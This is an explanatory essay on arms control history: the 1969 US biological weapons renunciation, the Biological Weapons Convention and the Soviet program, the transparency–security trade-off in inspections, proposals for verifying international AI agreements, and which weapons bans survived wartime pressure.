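Some of the officials who made the decision knew that the weapons could kill on a large scale. Vannoy said they would be highly effective against civilians, and another participant said experiments had shown they were extremely effective in air-conditioned buildings. In a footnote to the interagency paper, the Defense Department claimed that testing had shown the effects could be controlled, except in a strategic attack. But a scientist from the White House science office said there was little data on how well the weapons would work even against an island, and that commanders would rarely choose them. Trials at sea could not show how a disease would behave among soldiers with masks and vaccines, or whether it would spread beyond them.

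Biological weapons could cause mass death, but they had low military utility for the United States in 1969 because they added little to what its armed forces could already do. A weapon that might kill a city's population in two weeks was of little use to a country that could destroy the city in half an hour with nuclear weapons. The delay was also a serious defect on the battlefield, where commanders needed quick and predictable results. Officials recorded this judgment before Nixon made his decision, so the explanation avoids the circular reasoning that Maas warns of. It does not automatically apply to a state without nuclear weapons, a terrorist group, or a government with different war plans.

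### A ban without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. American officials worried about a ban that nobody could verify, but the decision to disarm unilaterally removed most of that objection. At the October meeting, William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would matter less if the United States had already limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that the government could then support a treaty for whatever benefits it offered. A bad treaty would not require the United States to give up anything more, and even an imperfect one might restrain other countries.

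The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together. It dropped that condition in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972. The treaty took effect in March 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its depositaries. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. They also promise never to acquire weapons or equipment designed to use such agents in war, and to destroy whatever they have or convert it to peaceful use.

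Biological agents have both peaceful and military uses, so whether a member of the convention may legally hold them depends on its purpose. Finding a dangerous microbe in a laboratory therefore does not prove a violation. The convention provides for no inspectors and no organization to employ them. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto an investigation.

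### The Soviet expansion

Soviet work on biological weapons began in the 1920s. In the early 1970s a group of scientists and officers persuaded the leadership to modernize and expand it. The best known of them was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. He argued that new methods in molecular biology could produce weapons that resisted vaccines and antibiotics. He also wanted money for a science that had fallen far behind during Stalin's campaign against genetics. Around 1973, a year after signing the BWC, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that made medical products and secretly did research for the military. The armed forces kept their own institutes at Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk.

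Most of what outsiders know about the program's size comes from scientists who left it. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, who took the name Ken Alibek in the United States, put the total workforce at about 60,000 in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He wrote that the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make some 300 tons of anthrax agent in a wartime mobilization, compared with the 220 pounds in the American stockpile of 1970. Other institutes worked on plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus. Alibek had built his career in the program, and scholars have questioned some of his claims about finished weapons. But later visits by foreign experts, Russian admissions and the buildings that remain confirm that the effort was enormous.

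Moscow expanded its program just as Washington abandoned its own. Alibek's explanation was that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. They could see that research continued at Fort Detrick, and the exception for defensive work would have covered much of what a secret weapons program needed. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested in 2000 that the FBI had made matters worse in the years around the renunciation by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American program. Such reports would have undermined the example that the rest of the US government was trying to set.

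In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church found that the CIA had kept a small collection of toxins and biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite Nixon's orders. Wampler thinks such revelations were a further reason for suspicion and probably an important motive for the Soviet program. They may have helped sustain the program, but they cannot explain its expansion, which had begun at least two years earlier.

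The disbelief may have been sincere, but scientists and officers who wanted laboratories, apartments and promotions also had an incentive to assume that an American program existed. Secrecy protected that assumption from anyone who might have questioned it. American forecasts of Soviet missiles had suffered from the same problem. In December 1991 Alibek, who had spent much of his career preparing to match an American offensive program, joined a Soviet delegation that visited Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and other American sites. He wrote that what he saw there, including neglected and converted buildings, finally persuaded him that the United States had no such program.

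Opportunity is another possible motive besides fear. If Soviet leaders believed Nixon, they had a chance to become the only superpower with biological weapons, at little risk of exposure. Alibek described plans to use some agents against distant cities in a total war and others against troops and supplies behind the front, so Soviet planners apparently saw uses that their American counterparts had dismissed. The archives that might show what the leadership expected remain largely closed. Both governments had large nuclear arsenals and similar information about what germs could do, yet they reached opposite conclusions. A weapon's military utility therefore depends on a government's war plans and on who advises it, as well as on the weapon itself.

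### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the admission

In early April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. Reports reached the West within months, and in 1980 the Carter administration raised the matter with Moscow (Mauroni's collection includes the exchanges). American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. Some independent scientists, including Meselson, thought the Soviet explanation plausible.

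Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. KGB officers had taken the hospital records, so the team used an official list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to work out where the victims had been. In *Science* in 1994, they reported that at least 66 people had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and animals had died of anthrax along the same line up to 50 kilometers away. On Monday 2 April the wind had blown steadily in that direction. The pattern matched a plume of spores from the compound and did not fit the meat story. The team estimated the release at between a few milligrams and almost a gram.

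An accidental leak of perhaps less than a gram had killed dozens of people downwind, confirming that anthrax could work as a weapon. The leak was also the best evidence outsiders had of a violation in the convention's first 14 years, but they took 13 years to interpret it with confidence.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and became the first insider to describe the whole effort to a Western government. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him at home. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms, but the experts saw large fermenters and explosive test chambers that made little sense for civilian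 research.

Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program to Bush, banned further work by decree and told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the Communist Party's leader at the time. In September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to mutual visits to settle the remaining doubts. Foreigners saw several civilian sites over the next two years, but Russia never opened its main military biological institutes, and the arrangement lapsed.

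### Why the United States did not return

The Soviet Union violated the BWC on a huge scale for at least 17 years after signing it, so the treaty failed as a bargain between rivals. The American decision of 1969 did hold, in the sense that the US armed forces never again had biological weapons. However, the CIA had disobeyed part of the order, and the boundaries of defensive research have been in dispute ever since. Wampler recounts that in September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret experiments under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, along with a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier form of anthrax. Some officials had worried that the work might breach the treaty.

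The United States strongly suspected from 1980 that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, and was nearly certain from 1989. It did not rearm, partly because the case for renunciation had never depended on Soviet restraint. Nixon's advisers had assumed that they could not detect a Soviet program. They argued that if one existed, nuclear weapons would deter its use and American biological weapons would not help. Confirmation that the program existed did not weaken that argument.

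Timing also helped, because the evidence was still disputed during the 1980s, when hostility was greatest. The Reagan administration damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviets and their allies of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists identified the substance as bee droppings. By the time Pasechnik removed most of the doubt, the Cold War was ending, and pressing Moscow to close the program looked more promising than an arms race. The United States meanwhile spent more on vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, which were a better response to a biological attack than a stock of germs and did not require leaving the treaty.

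Law and moral revulsion also made it harder for the United States to resume its biological weapons program. It is hard to say how much they mattered, since few people in the Pentagon were asking for the weapons. The history of chemical weapons suggests that they were not enough by themselves. Reagan persuaded Congress to restart chemical weapons production to counter the Soviet stockpile, in the same decade that his government was accusing Moscow of biological violations, though the armed forces had always valued chemical weapons more and no treaty yet banned possessing them.

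### Present accusations and the search for verification

The convention now has about 190 members, and the largest accuse each other of violating it. The State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025) examined the conduct of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to the Washington Times (2025), the report found that the Chinese military had continued research with possible weapons applications in 2024 and was using artificial intelligence in the work. The report also raised concerns about research in the other three countries and again judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programs. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* notes that the 2024 edition had cited Chinese military research on marine toxins that also have civilian uses.

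These findings are one country's judgments about its rivals, and the public versions omit most of the supporting intelligence. The history of the missile gap and yellow rain gives readers reason to be cautious about them. But the Soviet program was larger than most Western analysts had imagined, so the same caution applies to reassuring estimates.

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia made its own charge, that laboratories there were doing weapons research with American money. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories worked on public health and disease surveillance. Russia called a meeting of the convention's members, which reached no agreed conclusion, and then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with it. Most governments thought the charge baseless, but the complaint procedure could do little to settle it because the convention had no standing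 body of experts with the authority to examine the laboratories and report.

Members came closest to creating such a body in 2001, after more than six years of negotiation on a protocol with declarations and visits, but the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that it could reveal cheating, and feared that it would expose companies' confidential information and the American defensive research that Nixon had allowed to continue.

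In December 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block a result. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with a verification system based on artificial intelligence. But on 7 December 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the working group in Geneva that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). It also had no permanent body to follow scientific developments, which he said were making the means to build such weapons easier to obtain.

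Verification would have to cover more than diseases that infect people. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and to materiel (military equipment and supplies). The American stockpile of 1969 included wheat rust, a weapon against crops, which a government could grow today in a facility that looked much like one for agricultural research.

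## Monitoring: why inspection that would save an agreement can also prevent it

Inspections strict enough to reassure one government may endanger the other by exposing its secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main reason rivals so rarely limit arms. Fear of such exposure helped defeat the 2001 protocol on biological weapons.

### How the trade-off works

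Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In each period the two divide the value of something in dispute, such as territory. The first state can let inspectors in or shut them out, which leaves its rival with only spies and satellites. If it arms and succeeds, it can demand a larger share. The monitoring state can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up. An agreement spares both states the losses from arming and from these responses, and the monitoring state can use the savings to reward the other for not arming.

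Let V be the value an agreement saves, and G what a state gains by arming successfully instead of being caught and punished. Arming costs c per period and succeeds with probability a. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors detect it with probability m. With d as the discount factor, a state has no reason to arm secretly if:

**d·[a + m(1−a)]·V ≥ d·a·G − c**

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the chance that the arming is revealed, either because it succeeds or because monitors detect it, multiplied by the most the cheat could lose. Suppose the dispute is worth 10 in total, and a war today would give the monitoring state 5 and its rival 2. War destroys the other 3, so V = 3. If the rival could get 7 by arming first, then G = 5. With d = 0.9, a = 0.4 and c = 0.1, monitors need at least a 38 percent chance of detecting the arming in each period. If arming would bring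 the rival 8 instead of 7, they need about 60 percent.

Inspection also has an upper limit. The inspected state can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 3.5 to it in this example. The monitoring state can attack using what the inspectors have learned. If that knowledge raises its payoff from war from 5 to more than about 6.1, no division of the 10 will keep both states in the agreement. When the inspections needed to deter cheating reveal that much, no level of inspection can sustain the agreement.

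In Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would see any arming at once and could respond as well as it could have without an agreement. Agreements fail in the model because the monitoring state cannot promise not to exploit what else it learns. Coe and Vaynman, unlike Gan, treat the cost of monitoring as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race.

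The trade-off is worse when a site holds other secrets, and for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors must look more closely. Plants that make nuclear material are large and few, whereas engineers can turn the material into a bomb at almost any military base. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

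### Iraq after the Gulf War

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three settings with different weapons and governments. In each, they examined how tempting officials thought cheating would be, what those officials could detect without inspectors, and what they feared inspectors would expose. Coe and Vaynman then compared their findings with the agreements that followed.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but American intelligence could not supply it. Iraq concealed most of its biological program for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programs, but it kept obstructing inspectors.

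Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the obstructed visits involved Saddam's palaces or the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

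The recordings and the choice of sites are good evidence that fear for the regime shaped Iraq's behavior. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That claim is harder to accept because it assumes weapons were Washington's decisive reason for invading.

### The interwar powers and the superpowers

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty thought inspectors unnecessary for counting battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. Land and air forces were harder to monitor, because a country could recall trained conscripts quickly and airliner factories could switch to bombers. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War with some success, so inspection was feasible. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Its military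 stocks had run so low that they would have exposed the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was counting on British help against Germany.

Coe and Vaynman compare two pairs of Cold War negotiations. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. By 1972 they could agree to limit missiles in SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, because satellites let each side count the other's launchers without inspectors.

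The second pair concerns intermediate-range missiles, which satellites could easily miss because they moved on trucks. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept them at their own factories either. In the second round of talks, from 1985, the Americans proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

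Officials who dislike an agreement can always warn about spies, which weakens the comparison. Soviet leaders concluded that their military had resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds, so improving relations may have made the risk seem smaller. Even so, the new procedure addressed objections that both sides had recorded earlier, and disputes over inspection continued after most other terms were settled.

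### Technologies with civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply the trade-off to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also ask how integrated each technology is, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn about much else.

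| | Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties with various kinds of verification | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: treaties that relied on each side's own intelligence | Anti-satellite weapons since about 1970: talks but no treaty |

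A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors must go inside to check which it is doing. Governments have accepted such inspections because nuclear plants stand largely apart from the rest of the armed forces and the economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention wider military risks. They saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

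Space technology was harder to limit, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said they would never use the Shuttle as a weapon but could not find a good way to prove this. They also relied on satellites for so many military and civilian purposes that they feared what inspectors would learn. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

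Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting military missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had become larger and still launched from open pads. These differences made it easier for American analysts, who also had better satellites, to tell the missiles from the space rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of 29 historical episodes as strongly supporting their theory, but they also rated each technology high or low themselves, which gave them some room for judgment. They put AI in what they call the "dead zone", with anti-satellite weapons. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and both the armed forces and the economy are coming to depend on them. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect limits on military AI to fail and suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, although violations would then be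 discovered only after the damage.

Their verdict depends on what an agreement limits. If it covers every large training run, whatever the run's purpose, inspectors do not need to separate military from civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1930s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones. But it would have harmed the civilian economy too much. A cap on only the largest AI systems would do less economic damage than a general ban. Integration would still be a problem, since one data center may serve customers, do secret government work and train the next model.

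### What inspectors could check in AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could oversee uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work followed the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that there were no large hidden ones. The main checks differ in what they could expose and how close they are to use:

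| Check | What it could confirm | What else it could reveal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Where a country's computing capacity is | Sites that do secret military or intelligence work | Proposed, mainly to enforce export controls |
| Satellites, spies and site visits | Whether large data centers match declarations | Layouts and weak points useful to an attacker | Available, but less reliable for small sites |
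| Power meters and other sensors | Whether a site does more computing than declared | How busy a site is, including with secret work | Proposed; sensors and analysis need development |
| Training records, network taps and secure chips | Which models a site trained, and how | Models, data and code, if safeguards fail | In research, with major technical problems unsolved |
| Logs of internal computing, and outside evaluators | How a company uses its own models and chips | Research methods and plans | In trial at companies |

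States could also protect whistleblowers and interview staff. Baker and colleagues think these methods need relatively little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find. An accurate inventory of chips would also be difficult to establish. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines ways to locate chips because smugglers have evaded American export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

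A company can use a powerful model for its own research without releasing it, so outsiders may not know the model exists. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its purpose and the chip time it used. In their example, work on more capable models normally takes 66 percent of a company's compute and takes 20 percent during a slowdown. They argue that the basic version could not withstand companies' incentives to cheat, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

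Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the company's own figures on how it divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well staff oversee AI agents. The company also promised to host outside evaluators.

An outside review of Anthropic shows how the trade-off can arise even without rival governments. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

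Coe and Vaynman suggest that one way to ease the trade-off is an arrangement like this, in which a third party sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor and believe that the other could not infiltrate it. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections makes that harder to believe.

### Why compute limits weaken over time

A limit on compute restricts how much processing a developer may use, but not what the developer can achieve with it. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed eight times as much compute.

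Some leading models already need less compute than outsiders assume. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some of the models that advanced the frontier, so a cap at 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped them.

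Limits could instead apply to a measure of the model itself, such as pretraining loss, which shows how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower this loss, so a limit on it would cover some of the progress that a compute cap misses. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

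Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a large difference to a model's capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

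To keep up with progress in algorithms, inspectors would need to see how developers train their models, and those methods are among the secrets that companies and governments most want to protect. Inspecting buildings, chips and electricity use is safer, but it reveals less and less about what a model can do. An agreement could lower its compute cap regularly, but the parties would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and each would have reason to hide its best ones.

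### The case for optimism

Optimists point out that frontier AI relies on large data centers, which are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes that intelligence agencies probably know where they are. It would move most AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could see whether the chips were running. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they left the factory. Counting new chips would do less about those already smuggled.

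Some checks could confirm a fact about a model without showing the model to an inspector, much as the INF sensor identified banned missiles without revealing other designs. One method uses hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. During training, the developer records hashes of the model's internal values at regular intervals. An auditor later picks one part of the model and a short stretch of training to check.

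*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a procedure in which a protected area of a chip loads the part being checked, compares it with the recorded hashes and repeats the calculations. It then reports only a pass or a failure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals for a separate "guarantee processor" that would track the amount of computation and erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. Other proposals would prevent a large training run from starting until every party had approved it cryptographically.

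These methods would narrow the trade-off, but a government would have to trust that the hardware contained no hidden access for its maker or its rival. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. Cryptographic proofs that rely less on special chips have their own gaps. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a fast way to check which model produced an answer, but the method can reveal some of the model's internal values and has not been proven secure against every possible forgery.

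Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that determined states will be able to get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that better AI may also help cheats find weaknesses.

Verification does not have to be perfect, and several imperfect checks may together make cheating unattractive. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control. He advises against planning for the worst case and recommends starting the technical work before an agreement looks likely.

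Until verification tools are ready, governments may have to choose a blunter limit that is easier to check. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers. Inspectors could confirm that a site was switched off without seeing its models, but its owners would also lose the use of AI systems that the treaty was not meant to restrict.

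## Other weapons bans compared: which survived a security threat

Many limits failed even though violations, such as bombing cities or torpedoing merchant ships, were easy to detect. Several later treaties ended while each side could see fairly well what the other was doing. Other conditions must therefore matter too, such as how useful the weapon is, whether another weapon could do the same job, and whether the enemy could retaliate in kind.

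Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) is the broadest comparison of such limits, covering attempts from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to recent treaties. Paul Scharre directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute where Megan Lamberth also worked.

### Rules that broke in wartime

In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed to ban projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. The First World War began on 28 July 1914, and by August French troops were throwing tear gas grenades. In October Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant at British troops, with no effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. Germany argued that this did not violate the ban because it covered only projectiles.

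The limit on poison gas lasted less than nine months of the First World War. By then the front had been deadlocked since the autumn, and Germany feared that France would use gas first. False newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear. Both sides went on to fire 66 million gas shells, which killed about 90,000 people but did not decide the war.

The Hague delegates also banned dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years. In 1907 they renewed the ban and added a rule against bombarding undefended towns by any means, but Germany and France did not sign the renewal. Within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1914, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities.

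Governments tried again in 1939, when President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, on the grounds that the city was defended. But Hitler held back against Britain for almost a year and reserved for himself any decision to attack cities in reprisal. Scharre and Lamberth think he did so because Britain had a large bomber force, whereas Poland could barely retaliate.

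Mistakes eroded this restraint. Britain began bombing targets on German soil after a German raid on Rotterdam that newspapers said had killed 30,000 people, about 30 times the actual number. On 24 August 1940, German crews got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain then bombed Berlin and Hitler responded with the Blitz, each government believing it was retaliating.

The rules on submarines were hard to obey from the start. Under the customary law of naval war, a warship could sink a merchant ship only after warning it and providing for the safety of its crew. A submarine had no room for the crew, and on the surface it was easy to ram or shell. German submarine captains mostly followed the rules at first. But Britain had been arming merchant ships since 1913 and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile.

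In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. Three months later Germany retaliated by announcing that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. Germany partly returned to restraint in August 1915, after the United States protested the sinking of the liner Lusitania and another ship. That restraint lasted, with interruptions, until Germany abandoned it in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States entered the war that April.

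Treaties of 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships without solving the problem. Hitler ordered his navy to obey the rules on 3 September 1939 but relaxed the order within weeks, as armed British merchant ships reported submarines by radio. The United States abandoned the rules within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

### Treaties that governments left

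Peacetime limits ended more slowly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held Japan to three-fifths of the American tonnage in large warships. In 1930 Britain, Japan and the United States extended the limits to smaller ships, which caused a political crisis in Tokyo. Japanese naval leaders argued that the ratio left their country exposed to the American fleet. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. The other powers used the time to draft a new treaty with an "escalator clause" that would raise the limits if Japan stayed out.

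The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because the Bush administration wanted defenses against North Korea and Iran, neither of which was a party to it. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that Russia was complying with the treaty when the United States withdrew, and that some Americans had long hoped defenses would outmatch missiles.

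Countries outside the INF Treaty also weakened it. From 2007 Russia complained that it could not have missiles that China was free to build, and American strategists later raised the same concern. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of cheating, and in 2019 it withdrew. Perkovich suggests that cheating can be a sign that the military balance has shifted against the cheat since the treaty was negotiated. In that case, adjusting the terms might preserve a limit that punishment would not.

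Cheating does not always end agreements. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union while the Soviets were violating both the ABM Treaty and SALT II, the second agreement on strategic arms. SALT II, which the Senate never approved, is a weaker example than they suggest, because President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he stopped observing its limits in 1986.

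New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and blamed Western support for Ukrainian attacks. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, so it expired in February 2026. A successor was hard to negotiate partly because China was building up its arsenal. Perkovich explains that American officials want forces able to deter Russia and China at the same time, which looks to each of them like an attempt at superiority.

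The landmine convention lost members because of a threat from Russia, which had never joined. The convention, signed by 122 states in Ottawa in 1997, bans using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person comes near. China and the United States also stayed out. Finland and Ukraine talked of leaving as early as 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. But the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not recommend withdrawal until March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland announced its own plan two weeks later.

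All five have now left, with Poland's exit taking effect last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the convention for the duration of the war, but Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the text does not allow this. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest toll since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

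Lithuania also left the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and was the first state to do so. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, citing the Russian threat, and the exit took effect in March 2025, about three years after the invasion. Its neighbors Latvia and Poland had never joined, so of the three, only Lithuania had to leave to buy the weapons. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports further threats of procurement and proliferation this year.

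Egel and Vaynman argue that one country's breach rarely leads many others to follow. North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not have that effect, and neither did Syria's use of chemical weapons after it had joined the ban on them. Five countries did withdraw from the landmine ban at around the same time, but most other members stayed. The five faced the same threat and seem to have been reacting to Russia more than to one another.

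### Limits that held

Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. None made significant use of gas on the battlefield, even while bombing one another's cities. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use, but several powers had declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first.

Scharre and Lamberth give two reasons for this restraint. Commanders had learned in the previous war that gas would not win battles against troops with protective equipment, and each side expected the other to reply in kind. They also draw on Thomas Schelling's argument that enemies who cannot negotiate need a simple line that both can recognize. "No gas" was such a line, whereas limits on bombing depended on what a crew aimed at and how accurately. Leaders could also keep gas in depots under central control,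 but bombers were already flying missions, and a lost crew could break the rule by accident.

Fear of retaliation was probably the stronger of the two reasons. Gas still had some use, since it forced soldiers to wear masks that made it hard to see, breathe and shoot. Germany had also developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than mustard gas. Nobody had tried them in battle, so nobody could conclude from the earlier war that they were useless. Japan did use gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with.

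In 1995 governments banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Several armed forces could have built such weapons, but none has fielded them. They give up little by complying, because they may still dazzle an enemy temporarily with lasers or kill with conventional weapons. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that the ban would survive if lasers fired for other purposes often blinded soldiers, which has not yet happened in any war. They expect that armies would then soon start blinding soldiers on purpose.

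The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. It lets states visit one another's installations on the Moon, but has no procedure for inspecting satellites. The superpowers gave up little by signing it, because an orbiting warhead passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to maintain and control than a missile in a silo or submarine. The Soviet Union later deployed missiles that could send a warhead partway around the Earth. The United States did not treat this as a violation because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

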